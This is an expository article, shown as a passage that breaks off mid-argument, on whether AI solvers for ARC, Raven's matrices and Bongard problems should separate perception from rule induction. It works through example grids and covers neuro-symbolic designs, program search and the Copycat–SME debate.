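# Separating Perception from Rule Induction in Abstraction Tasks

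## What would it mean to separate seeing a puzzle from finding its rule?

In an abstraction task, a solver must find a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Psychologists have measured intelligence with such tasks since the 1930s, and AI researchers use them to test whether a machine can handle unfamiliar problems. Solving one takes both perception and rule induction. Perception means turning the raw input, pixels or coloured cells, into a description of the objects, their properties and their relations to one another. Rule induction means finding a general rule that explains all the examples.

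One school of AI argues for separation, a design in which one part of a machine perceives the puzzle and passes a scene description (a list of objects, properties and relations) to another part, which finds the rule. Some critics reply that what a solver should see depends on the rule it is looking for. Others reply that an end-to-end model, one network trained from raw input to answer, does both jobs better.

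### Three families of tasks

Most of the recent argument has been about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC task has one or more test inputs and a few demonstrations, usually two to five (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). Each demonstration pairs an input grid with its correct output grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The designers assume only what small children know: that objects persist, how to count, and what makes a shape closed or symmetrical. No task needs language or facts about the world.

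The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and then fills every cell, as the benchmark's code repository, ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2*, explains. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* require exactly two predicted outputs per test input, and one of them must match the true answer in every cell to earn credit. A 10×10 grid has 10¹⁰⁰ possible fillings, so luck plays almost no part. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, count 45 tasks with several test inputs among the 120 in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark. The official leaderboard gives partial credit for these tasks, while a stricter count credits a task only when all its outputs are right, so two reports on the same system can differ a little.

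The psychologist John Raven devised Raven's Progressive Matrices in the 1930s as an intelligence test. The usual item is a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from a set of candidates. The complete rows serve as demonstrations. If the number of shapes rises by one across each complete row, it should rise by one across the last. The relevant features (shape, size, number, shading) come from a short, familiar list. The difficulty is mostly in how several rules combine.

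Bongard problems are nearly the reverse. They come from Mikhail Bongard's 1970 book *Pattern Recognition*, and each has twelve drawings, six that share a concept and six that lack it. The solver must state the difference in words. Some differences are plain, such as triangles against quadrilaterals, but others depend on a feature that nobody would have listed beforehand. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of shapes with a horizontal "neck" against shapes with a vertical one. *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk, 2024) discusses a problem whose left-hand drawings each contain a single line. Those six drawings alone might equally be about curves or centred objects. The solver can tell that the concept is the number of lines only by comparing them with the right-hand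 drawings, which each contain two.

Researchers also run an easier version in which they give the solver the rule and ask it to sort held-out drawings. Langenfeld and colleagues call this verification. A system can do well at it without having found a rule, and the same caution applies to many systems outside the Bongard literature.

### One small task, worked through

Here is a demonstration in the style of ARC, using ARC's colour numbers (0 for black, 5 for grey, 2 for red).

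```
Input         Output
0000000000    0000000000
0550000000    0550000000
0550005550    0550005550
0000005550    0000005550
0000000000    0000000000
0000000000    0000000000
0055500000    0022200000
0055500000    0022200000
0055500000    0022200000
0000000000    0000000000
```

Perception has to turn a hundred digits into three blocks. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method. It treats the most common colour as background, which in the input above is 0, with 81 cells. It then starts from any other cell and keeps adding non-background cells that touch the group, diagonals included, until there are no more to add. The resulting group is one object. The method repeats this until every non-background cell belongs to an object, and records some facts about each object.

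| Object | Colour | Cells | Top-left cell (row, column) | Height × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | grey | 4 | 2, 2 | 2 × 2 |
| B | grey | 6 | 3, 7 | 2 × 3 |
| C | grey | 9 | 7, 3 | 3 × 3 |

Applying the same procedure to the output grid gives the same table, except that C is red. So the rule recolours C, and the induction step is to work out why it selects C. C is the largest block, the lowest, the tallest, and the only one with nine cells, and a single demonstration is not enough to determine which of these properties the rule uses.

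Suppose that in a second demonstration an eight-cell block at the top of the grid, two cells high and four wide, turns red, while a five-cell vertical bar and a three-cell horizontal bar below it stay grey. This rules out "lowest", "tallest" and "nine cells", but "Recolour the block with the most cells red" still fits.

Now the test input, with the output that this rule gives:

```
Test input    Output
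0000000000    0000000000
0500000000    0500000000
0500005550    0500002220
0500005550    0500002220
0500005550    0500002220
0555505550    0555502220
0000000000    0000000000
0000000000    0000000000
0055000000    0055000000
0000000000    0000000000
```

Perception identifies an L of 8 cells, a block of 12 and a pair, and the rule selects the block. But both demonstrations contained only filled rectangles, so "recolour the object with the largest bounding box" fits them just as well. On this grid, that rule would select the L, whose bounding box covers 20 cells. Even with a perfect description of the scene, a solver needs some way to choose among the rules that fit the demonstrations.

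People make similar mistakes. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for small programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC tasks, using a dataset of more than 1,700 participants. They found programs for about half of these answers. Of the mistakes they could model, about 21% matched a rule that works on some demonstrations and fails on others, such as choosing the rightmost object when the task called for the least common one. Another 1.7% matched a rule that reproduces every demonstration but gives the wrong test output, as the bounding-box rule would here.

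### Separation written formally

Write a task as *n* demonstrations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a test input xₙ₊₁. Perception is a function *p* that maps a single grid to a scene description. Induction looks for a rule *r* such that

r(p(xᵢ)) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n,

and application computes r(p(xₙ₊₁)). A direct solver is instead one function *f* that takes the whole task, demonstrations and test input together, and returns the answer. Nothing in *f* has to correspond to an object or to a rule, though a trained network may of course develop something like either one inside.

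*p* takes one grid at a time, so it must describe that grid without knowing the rule or seeing the other grids. This is a strong assumption, and some critics reject separation because of it. An ARC answer is a grid, so *r* has to finish by drawing one, and the description must contain enough detail to draw from. The table of blocks in the worked example is enough for filled rectangles, but it would fail for the L, since several shapes have eight cells and a five-by-four box. Perception would have to pass on the L's individual cells as well, and whoever designs *p* has to foresee this need.

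Whether a system separates perception doesn't determine whether it states a rule. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) divides ARC solvers into those that find a program and run it (induction) and those that predict the output grid directly from the examples (transduction). A language model that reads raw digits and writes a Python program does induction without separate perception, while a network that receives a list of objects and predicts the answer directly has separate perception but states no rule.

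### Neuro-symbolic systems, DSLs and program search

A neuro-symbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs, though the term is used loosely. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Henry Kautz lists six ways of joining the two, but it uses a stricter definition, in which a network's learning must be combined with actual logical reasoning. The arrangement in Kautz's list that comes closest to separating perception from rule induction is one where, as *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) summarises it, a network converts pixels into a symbolic data structure and a symbolic reasoner takes over. This handover is delicate, and *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the network's output must be in a language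 the reasoner can process and that the symbols must mean the same thing on both sides.

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small set of operations from which a solver builds candidate rules as programs. LeGris and colleagues use an open-source DSL for ARC with 160 functions, and in a simplified version of it the three-block rule takes three lines:

```
blocks  = objects(grid)
biggest = argmax(blocks, size)
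output  = fill(grid, red, biggest)
```

The rule is short because someone already built "find the objects" and "take the one with the most" into the language. The program starts from the raw grid and calls the object finder as one of its steps, so a search over such programs can also search over ways of perceiving the grid. Using a DSL therefore does not by itself separate perception from rule induction. The solver in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) is closer to the formal definition. Its operations, such as recolouring, each turn one input object into one output object, and its programs are sets of rules that pair a condition with an action.

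Program search looks for a program that reproduces every demonstration, written either in a domain-specific language (DSL) or in an ordinary language such as Python. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a survey, explains that a restricted language makes the search feasible by excluding most irrelevant programs. Even so, the number of candidates grows quickly with program length. With 160 functions, there are about 4 million sequences of three and about 17 trillion sequences of six, not counting the choice of arguments. Many recent solvers therefore have a language model propose programs and then run each one on the demonstrations. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tried an evolutionary search without a language model over their own 91-function DSL, and it found no program that fitted all the demonstrations for any of the 120 tasks. With a model proposing programs, they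 found a fitting program for 106 tasks but solved at most 68. On at least 38 tasks, therefore, they found a program that fitted every demonstration but implemented the wrong rule.

### How strong is the separation?

Researchers use the word "separate" for at least three arrangements, and evidence for one of them need not carry over to the others.

Under strict separation, the reasoner receives only the scene description, so it cannot use anything that perception missed. Małkiński and colleagues test this kind of setup on Bongard problems. A vision-language model (VLM), a large model that takes images and text and produces text, describes each drawing in isolation and then has to state the rule from the twelve descriptions alone.

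In joint training the two parts remain distinct, and the reasoner still works from symbols, but errors in the final answer feed back and change how perception behaves. The usual illustration is digit addition with DeepProbLog, a system that connects neural networks to probabilistic logic. The network sees two handwritten digits, say a 3 and a 5, and the only label is their total. For each image it outputs a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the logical part adds up the ways of reaching 8:

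P(total = 8) = P₁(0)·P₂(8) + P₁(1)·P₂(7) + … + P₁(8)·P₂(0).

Training raises this probability over many pairs, and the network can learn to read digits that nobody has labelled. The programmers supply the addition rule, so the system does not have to find it. The feedback also does not guarantee that the network learns the right symbols. Marra and colleagues describe a weaker variant with three images, where the only requirement is that the first two predicted digits sum to the third. A network can satisfy this requirement by reading every image as 0. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the network learns wrong symbols that still give right answers under the known rule.

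The weakest arrangement adds the description as a hint and leaves the raw input in place. Much of the published evidence for separation concerns this arrangement, including some from work presented as a stronger separation. Das and colleagues say their design principle is to explicitly separate perception from rule induction, but in most cases their final solver is a language model that receives the original demonstrations and test grid along with the hint. The hint can also include a proposed rule, such as filling every enclosed cavity of a blue object with yellow, so it isn't limited to perception. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, have a VLM describe each image in isolation, which keeps clues about the rule out of the descriptions. But in their formal definition, the reasoning stage receives both the image and its description.

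If a hint raises the score, the description was useful to that solver. It may still not have been enough on its own, since a solver that still has the grid can look up whatever the description left out. The improvement may not even come from the content of the description. Das and colleagues acknowledge that removing their hints also changes the preprocessing, the context in the prompt and the structure of the model calls. The more informative design tests the description alone and the description with the image on the same problems, as Małkiński and colleagues do when they repeat their text-only test with the image of the whole problem added.

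## Why might separating the two help?

### Fewer rules to search

The simplest argument for separation is that a scene description leaves fewer candidate rules to try. The first demonstration of the three-block task has 19 grey cells. A rule that recolours individual cells could select any of 2¹⁹, or 524,288, sets. Once perception has grouped the cells into three blocks, a rule that recolours whole blocks can select only 2³, or 8, sets.

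The saving grows with the length of the rule. Suppose a rule is a sequence of three operations from a DSL with 22 operations, the number in Das and colleagues' ARC system. Suppose also, for illustration, that each operation has 20 possible settings, such as a colour, a direction or a choice of object. Each step then has 22 × 20 = 440 options, so there are 440³, or about 85 million, possible programs. If the object list leaves only 3 plausible settings per operation, also an illustrative figure, each step has 66 options, and 66³, or about 287,000, programs remain. A computer that tests 1,000 programs a second would need almost a day for the full set and under five minutes for the reduced one.

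Even with the object list, the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. There are about 19 million four-step programs and 1.25 billion five-step ones. The compute needed to search every three-step program without the list is enough to search every four-step program with it, but not every five-step one.

This assumes that the right program is still in the reduced set. If the DSL lacks an operation that the rule needs, the solver either tries everything and finds nothing, or finds a wrong program that happens to fit. On the three-block task, a DSL that can compare bounding boxes but can't count cells would leave the solver with the bounding-box rule, and more searching would not help. The object list can also omit a setting that the rule needs. If it keeps the right setting 95% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, a three-step program stays in the set 86%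 of the time.

### Learning from few examples

A solver with fewer candidates also needs fewer demonstrations to choose among them. Suppose each demonstration eliminates 99% of the remaining wrong programs. Three demonstrations would leave about 85 wrong programs out of 85 million, but fewer than one, on average, out of 287,000.

In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) make the general point in terms of inductive bias, anything that leads a learner to prefer one solution to another regardless of the data. A strong bias often lets a learner manage with less data but makes it less flexible. In one of their examples, balls are joined by springs. If a network applies the same learned function to every pair of balls, a single scene with four balls gives it twelve examples of how one ball acts on another. The researchers also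 warn that a bias that doesn't match the problem can make results worse.

People seem to learn quickly for a similar reason. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) point out that infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid, so a child doesn't have to relearn this for each new task. The designers of ARC assume much the same knowledge.

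Separation also allows perception and rule induction to learn from different data. In *Take A Step Back*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) note that visual reasoning datasets are small because labelling the rule behind a puzzle takes much more work than labelling a triangle. A separate perception module could learn from the simpler labels, which are more plentiful. But those labels have to teach the distinctions that the puzzles use, and the same study gives some reason to doubt that they would. Training the perception networks first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changed accuracy on three puzzle datasets by less than three points, up on one and down on the other two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs are too unlike the puzzles.

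### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, illustrates the difficulty with an experiment from the 1990s. He trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for instance. The last digit had always been 0 in training. A symbolic rule such as "output = input" works for odd numbers too, because it applies to whatever value the variable takes.

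A second difficulty arises when a scene contains several objects. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple and a green pear switch on all four units, as do a green apple and a red pear, so the units can't distinguish the two scenes. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, treat this as one case of a wider problem, that networks have no flexible way to bind together information about the same object. A list of objects solves this problem because each entry holds one object's colour and shape.

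Networks that work on objects and relations can generalise well. Battaglia and colleagues report that networks trained to predict a physical system one step ahead could simulate thousands of steps and handle systems with half or twice as many objects as in training. But these networks take a graph of objects and relations as input, so the results concern reasoning from a good description. A rule that holds for any object helps little if perception fails on unfamiliar scenes. Experiments with object-centric models, which have to find the objects themselves, are a better test of the whole argument.

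### Checking rules and tracing errors

A solver that states its rule as a program can run the program on every demonstration and reject it if a single cell is wrong. A network that predicts the answer directly has no program to check. This advantage comes from stating the rule rather than from separation, since a Python program that starts from the raw grid is just as easy to check. Separation adds a risk, because the check can reject the correct rule if the perception module merges two touching blocks in one demonstration. A program can also pass the check and still be wrong, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found.

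A stronger argument for separation is that it makes errors easier to trace. If the answer is wrong, an engineer can check the scene description to see whether the fault is there or in the rule. Marcus argues that the opacity of neural networks may not matter much when a network works alone, but could matter a great deal when engineers have to debug a larger system that contains it. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) likewise suggest in *Neural-Symbolic Computing* that a logic network on top of a deep network could help a system explain its decisions.

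Zhang and colleagues inadvertently show how hard it is to diagnose a failure without a description to inspect. They examined why MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, failed a puzzle in the style of Raven's matrices. In a caption, they attribute the failure to not recognising the elements, but in the main text they write that the model identified the object and failed on the arrangement rule. A written scene description would help to settle the matter, provided that its symbols mean what they appear to mean, which they do not in a reasoning shortcut.

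### One reasoner for several domains

Photographs and line drawings look very different, but "same", "different" and "one more than before" mean the same thing in both. So perhaps one reasoner could serve many domains, each with its own perception. Zhang and colleagues built their study around this idea. In their preferred design, each dataset has its own encoder, a network that turns images into features, and all the datasets share one reasoner. A small output network for each dataset produces the answer. They call the features "symbols", but the features are lists of numbers that need not correspond to objects or properties.

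They compared four designs on five datasets. RAVEN consists of computer-generated matrices with eight answer choices. CVR asks for the odd one out of four images, and the part of SVRT that they used asks whether two shapes are the same. Bongard-LOGO (drawings) and Bongard-HOI (photographs of people using objects) are Bongard problems in which the solver sorts new images instead of stating the concept. Every encoder was a standard image network, and every reasoner was a plain fully connected one. They gave shared parts more parameters to make the comparison fair. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

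| Design | RAVEN | CVR | SVRT | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own encoder, own reasoner | 53.4 | 74.0 | 86.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Own encoder, shared reasoner | 55.7 | 72.4 | 86.6 | 57.7 | 69.6 |
| Shared encoder, own reasoner | 42.1 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 63.2 |
| Both shared | 35.9 | 55.5 | 51.6 | 52.7 | 60.8 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Sharing the reasoner lowers the average score by about one point, while sharing the encoder lowers it by about fifteen. This is good evidence that these tasks can share later layers more easily than earlier ones, but much weaker evidence for separation. The design in the top row is an end-to-end model for each dataset, and it does slightly better on average than the design with a shared reasoner. The single-dataset models score higher elsewhere in the paper, where they lead the shared reasoner by about six points on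 CVR and SVRT and nine on Bongard-HOI.

Another experiment cut the trained encoders short at various depths and attached a shared reasoner at the cut. On RAVEN, accuracy peaked at 56.5% after four blocks of layers and fell to 39.1% after ten. On SVRT, it was barely above chance after four blocks and reached 88.9% after ten. Zhang and colleagues treat the point where accuracy levels off as the end of perception. This boundary is uncertain because a reasoner can make up for some missing perception, and an encoder's later layers may already do some reasoning. Still, the result suggests that different puzzles need different amounts of processing before a shared reasoner can work from the encoder's output.

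In the most interesting test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a reasoner transfers to a new task. They trained it on one to four datasets, froze it, and trained a new encoder and output network around it to predict collisions. With 1,000 samples from each dataset, the error was between 13.8 and 18.0 after training on one dataset and 5.9 after training on all four. More datasets also meant more samples, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, since 3,000 samples from a single dataset gave an error of 9.9 at best. Still, a model trained specifically for collisions did better, with an error of 2.9, and the new encoder and output network may have done some of the reasoning.

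None of these systems outputs a rule. SVRT's rule never changes, so a network can learn it once from 200,000 training problems. RAVEN and the two Bongard datasets require networks to respond to a rule that varies from problem to problem, but the networks first train on thousands of similar problems. Zhang and colleagues also tried a neuro-symbolic reasoner, which did worst of the five types on eight of nine datasets. The encoders supplied features rather than discrete symbols, so this result doesn't count strongly against the symbolic approach.

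More recently, Das and colleagues adapted their ARC system to KiVA, a benchmark of visual analogies. They could reuse the general method but needed a new set of operations.

### What the founding texts argue

Supporters of separation often cite the works above and Henry Kautz's classification of neuro-symbolic designs. For example, Das and colleagues cite d'Avila Garcez and colleagues when they propose separating perception from rule induction, and Battaglia and colleagues when they say that end-to-end models entangle the two. But most of these works make the broader argument that machines need to represent objects, relations and rules in some form.

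Marcus comes closest to arguing for separation. He considers deep learning excellent at perceptual classification and symbolic systems excellent at inference and abstraction, and he proposes combining them. But he also stresses that the brain continually integrates these abilities, and that seeing a scene already draws on abstract knowledge about objects and lighting. This fits poorly with a perception module that finishes before reasoning starts.

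Lake and colleagues make a different distinction, between recognising patterns and building causal models that explain what one sees. They want to build on neural networks, and expect that future ones may learn about physics and other minds or have that knowledge built in. Their argument is about what a machine should learn, and a single network could in principle learn it.

Battaglia and colleagues wanted networks whose structure favours objects and relations but whose functions are learned, and they explicitly rejected the choice between hand-engineering and end-to-end learning. They also admitted that, in 2018, no single method could reliably extract discrete objects from raw input. They thought a description should sometimes change after it is made. For example, if an object shatters during a simulation, its entry should split into several.

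D'Avila Garcez and colleagues aim to integrate learning with reasoning, and in their main definition a neural network computes both. KBANN, an early system of this kind, set a network's weights so that the network carried out given if-then rules. Putting logic on top of perception is only one of the designs in their survey. In their example, which is close to strict separation, a fixed detector finds parts of objects in an image, and a logic network learns how the parts relate to whole objects.

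Kautz's list classifies designs and doesn't itself recommend the one in which a network passes symbols to a reasoner. Other entries include a symbolic search that calls a neural network, as in the Go program AlphaGo, and a network that calls a symbolic reasoner. Kautz's later work is closer to the second of these. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes that work as giving large language models formal reasoning tools.

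Belle and Marcus still make the broader case in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, arguing that scaling up neural networks is not enough. For its research summit in October 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation described frontier systems as increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic. Such systems mix methods, but they may or may not have a separate perception stage.

Finally, Greff and colleagues prefer symbol-like behaviour to emerge within a single neural network, rather than having a network turn raw data into symbols for a separate reasoner. This is partly because a single network needs less engineering for each task. It also avoids a rigid interface between the lower and higher levels, so they can keep adapting to each other. Greff and colleagues also hold that what counts as an object depends on the context and the task. If they are right, a perception module that has no information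 about the task may divide the scene into the wrong objects.

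## Why might seeing depend on the rule?

### One object or two?

What counts as an object may depend on the task, even in very simple grids. Suppose the rule is "recolour the largest object red". The input below has two possible outputs, depending on whether cells that touch only at a corner belong to the same object.

```
Input         Output if corners join   Output if they don't
0000000000    0000000000               0000000000
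0550005550    0220005550               0550002220
0550005550    0220005550               0550002220
0005500000    0002200000               0005500000
0005500000    0002200000               0005500000
0000000000    0000000000               0000000000
```

The two grey squares have four cells each, and the block on the right has six. If corner contact joins cells, the squares form one object of eight cells, which is the largest and turns red. If not, the six-cell block is the largest object. Only the output favours one reading over the other, and under strict separation the perception step can't compare the input with the output.

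A wrong choice can go unnoticed because a rule may still fit the example. Suppose the right-hand output is correct but perception joins corners, as in the method Das and colleagues describe. The reasoner receives two objects, of eight and six cells, and the six-cell one turns red, so "recolour the smallest object" fits. Now suppose the middle output is correct but perception keeps the squares apart. The reasoner receives objects of four, four and six cells, and both four-cell objects turn red, so "recolour the smallest objects" fits. Either mistake turns "largest" into "smallest". If the test grid contains blocks of two, four and nine cells, all well apart, the solver will read the grid correctly but recolour the two-cell block instead of the nine-cell one.

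A second demonstration in which all the blocks stand apart would rule out "smallest". But a solver that can't change its grouping would then be stuck, because neither "largest" nor "smallest" would fit both demonstrations.

### The case against ready-made descriptions

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made the general version of this argument in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They use "high-level perception" to mean making sense of data in terms of concepts, as when a chess player sees a threat on the board. People can perceive the same data in many ways, depending on the context and their state of mind. Chalmers and colleagues conclude that forming a suitable representation is central to intelligent thought, and that a program that starts from a hand-made representation skips much of the problem.

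Chalmers and colleagues give the example of BACON, a program whose creators credited it with rediscovering Kepler's third law of planetary motion. They accuse the creators of "20-20 hindsight". Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, explain that BACON received exactly the data it needed to derive the law, so a beginning physics student could have made the remaining deduction. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them.

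They criticize the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy, on similar grounds. SME takes two situations, such as an atom and the solar system, each described by a set of logical statements. It pairs statements that use the same relation, rejects any combination that gives one item two partners, and ranks matches higher when many of their relations fit together into a system. But someone has to supply the statements, and the result depends on how they do it.

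Melanie Mitchell, who developed the rival program Copycat with Hofstadter, illustrates this in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with Joe Biden's description of himself as a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. A programmer might write this as a relation between two things, Biden and the future generation, but write the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation among three: the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County. SME would then fail to pair the two statements, though it could succeed if the programmer wrote them differently.

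Supporters of SME could reply that a separate module might one day build the representations and pass them to SME. Chalmers and colleagues reject this even in principle. They argue that a representation has to suit the context and the task, so building it and using it must interact continually.

The charge of hindsight is convincing, and it also applies to ARC solvers. An engineer who adds a cavity-filling operation after seeing puzzles about cavities has done some of the solver's perceiving, although hidden test tasks limit how much this can help. The claim that perception can't be separated from rule induction goes much further. It is true only if no description made in advance could work for a wide range of tasks, and examples of bad descriptions can't show that.

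### How Copycat combines perception and mapping

Copycat was the critics' alternative. Its problems are abstraction tasks with a single demonstration, such as "If aabc changes to aabd, how should ijkk change?" Hofstadter and Mitchell discuss several answers in *The Copycat Project*. The obvious rule is to replace the rightmost letter with the next one in the alphabet, which gives ijkl. Most people find this crude because it ignores the double k. They see kk as a unit and change both letters, giving ijll. A few people also notice the double a and match aa with kk. The strings then correspond in reverse, so c corresponds to i. Since ijkk goes backwards through the alphabet when read from right to left, the change should go backwards too, so i becomes h, giving hjkk.

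To reach such answers, Copycat uses a network of about 60 concepts, a workspace where it builds an interpretation of the strings, and a pool of small procedures called codelets. At the start, the workspace contains only the letters, with labels on the leftmost and rightmost ones. The program picks codelets at random, favouring the more urgent ones. Some look for relations between neighbouring letters and soon group the two k's. Others look for counterparts in different strings, and one may link aa to kk because both are doubled letters.

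Because aa is at the left end of its string and kk is at the right end of its string, the link between them makes "leftmost" correspond to "rightmost". This activates the concept "opposite", which labels two connections in the network, one between left and right and one between successor and predecessor. Activating "opposite" shortens both connections, and the shorter a connection is, the more readily the program substitutes one concept for the other. The program therefore becomes more likely to read ijkk from right to left, with each letter the alphabetical predecessor of the one before it. The description p(ijkk) now depends on aabc, which strict separation forbids.

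A variable called temperature controls how random the choices are. It is high when the workspace contains little coherent structure and falls as a consistent reading emerges. When one object is twice as salient as another, a codelet is twice as likely to attend to it at a medium temperature, almost equally likely to attend to either at a very high temperature, and much more than twice as likely to attend to the salient one at a very low temperature. If the program gets stuck, the temperature can rise again, which makes it easier to tear down old groupings and build new ones.

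Copycat has to find a rule, and it doesn't separate perception from rule induction. But it starts with letters that are already identified, its designers chose all its concepts by hand, and it retains nothing from one run to the next. It shows that this kind of interaction can work in a small domain, but not that a more modular program would fail there.

### The reply: separate parts that take turns

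Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, defend SME. They agree that perception and comparison affect each other, but deny that this makes them inseparable. They point out that the lungs and the circulation depend heavily on each other, yet physiologists still learn a lot by studying them as separate systems. In their account, distinct processes alternate between building and using representations. They call the idea that perception finishes before reasoning begins a straw man.

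Their main example is PHINEAS, a program that contains SME and learns physical theories by analogy. In one test, it received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no concept of heat flow, so it looked for a similar case and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME matched temperature to pressure, and PHINEAS proposed a new process like liquid flow. But it was unclear what served as the path for the flow. PHINEAS filled this gap with its background knowledge that an immersed object touches the liquid, then tested whether the completed theory explained the observations. Comparison thus exposed a gap, and filling it produced a fuller description that allowed further comparison.

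This is good evidence that separate modules can take turns, but weaker evidence about perception, because PHINEAS began with a description of how the temperatures changed and then worked on the explanation. Forbus and colleagues stress that the same objection applies to Copycat. The program has no access to the shapes of its letters, so it couldn't detect that b is an upside-down p. They add that Mitchell's own analysis of Copycat distinguishes the parts that build representations from the parts that compare them.

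Forbus and colleagues also question whether Copycat is more flexible than SME. Take the problem "if abc changes to abd, what does Mercury, Venus, Earth change to?" SME could choose Mercury, Venus, Mars if it had the order of the planets from the sun and the order of the alphabet. It would match the two orderings without being given a link between them, while Copycat would need an explicit link between "closer to the sun" and "earlier in the alphabet". Forbus and colleagues regard Copycat's hand-set links as the same tailoring that the critics complain about.

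Morrison and Dietrich had already tried to reconcile the two sides. They argue that SME reflects a "horizontal" view of analogy, which seeks a process common to many subjects, while Copycat reflects a "vertical" view, which follows one small subject from simple perception up to concepts. SME models how someone understands another person's analogy. If a teacher says that an atom is like the solar system, the student may already have suitable descriptions of both, so hand-coding those descriptions is fair. Copycat is closer to modelling how someone produces a new analogy. A complete theory would need both views, but Morrison and Dietrich don't offer such a theory.

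Their distinction between understanding an analogy and producing one also helps with abstraction tasks. An ARC solver doesn't have to search its memory for the demonstrations, but nobody tells it which features correspond. In that respect its task is closer to producing an analogy, so the justification for SME's hand-made descriptions doesn't apply.

The two sides still emphasise different things in later work. In *Extending SME to handle large-scale cognitive modeling* (2017), Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues still argued for core comparison processes that serve tasks from visual perception to conceptual change. Mitchell still thought in 2021 that building representations and mapping between them should be interwoven.

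### Changing a description after a failed match

Re-representation means rewriting a description so that a failed comparison can succeed. Forbus and colleagues give the example of two statements, "Fred is louder than Gina" and "Bruno is bigger than Peewee". As written, they contain different relations and SME can't match them. But they can be rewritten with the same relation:

```
greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina))
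greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee))
```

Now both use "greater", and the match also pairs loudness with size. The new form makes explicit what the two situations have in common.

Children may do something similar. Forbus and colleagues describe a study by Laura Kotovsky and Gentner in which four-year-olds had to decide whether black-grey-black goes with big-little-big or with big-big-little. At first they chose at random. They began to see the match after a lot of practice with patterns of one kind, or after learning a word for the pattern, such as "symmetry".

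But a program can rewrite only the information it has. In the grey-squares example, it could split the eight-cell object into two squares if the description listed every cell, but not if the description gave only a colour, a size and a position. According to Mitchell, SME does little rewriting in the published examples and relies almost entirely on another module to build its representations first.

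### What do people do?

People's descriptions of a figure seem to depend on what they compare it with. In an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Medin and colleagues, people listed what an ambiguous hand-like figure had in common with another figure. They said it had three prongs when the other figure had three, and four when the other had four. Chalmers and colleagues could cite this as evidence that perception depends on context. Forbus and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, suggest instead that early vision finds only bumps in the outline, and that comparison then settles which bumps count as prongs. They also note that nobody could see six prongs, so the figure itself limits what people can see.

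Learning can change which parts people see. *The development of features in object concepts* (Philippe Schyns, Robert Goldstone and Jean-Pierre Thibaut, 1998) argues that people have no fixed list of visual features and create new ones as they learn categories. In one supporting experiment, people learned to classify unfamiliar cell-like shapes. Some first learned a category defined by a compound part, and others first learned categories defined by each half of it. The first group tended to treat the compound as one feature, and the second as two. This is much like choosing whether to see one grey object or two.

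Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2016) take the opposing view in *Cognition does not affect perception*. They examine many experiments that seem to show that beliefs, desires or intentions change what people see, and argue that none of them actually shows this. They think some of the experiments measured judgement rather than perception. For example, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper, but not when experimenters gave them a convincing, unrelated reason for wearing it. Without that reason, participants had probably guessed the purpose of the study and adjusted their answers. Firestone and Scholl accept that people can choose where to attend, but think this changes the input to vision rather than how vision works.

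These positions can be combined. Early vision could operate independently of a person's current beliefs, while long practice changes the features it supplies, and attention and comparison determine which of those features matter. People would then have a partly separate perception stage, but it would not produce a finished list of objects. A machine doesn't have to work the same way.

### When is a description enough?

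The dispute has a precise core. Let *g* be the correct rule, written as a function from a raw grid *x* to the right output. A description *p* is sufficient for *g* if a reasoner that sees only *p(x)* could in principle compute *g(x)* for every grid. This is possible exactly when, for any two grids *x* and *x′*,

if p(x) = p(x′), then g(x) = g(x′).

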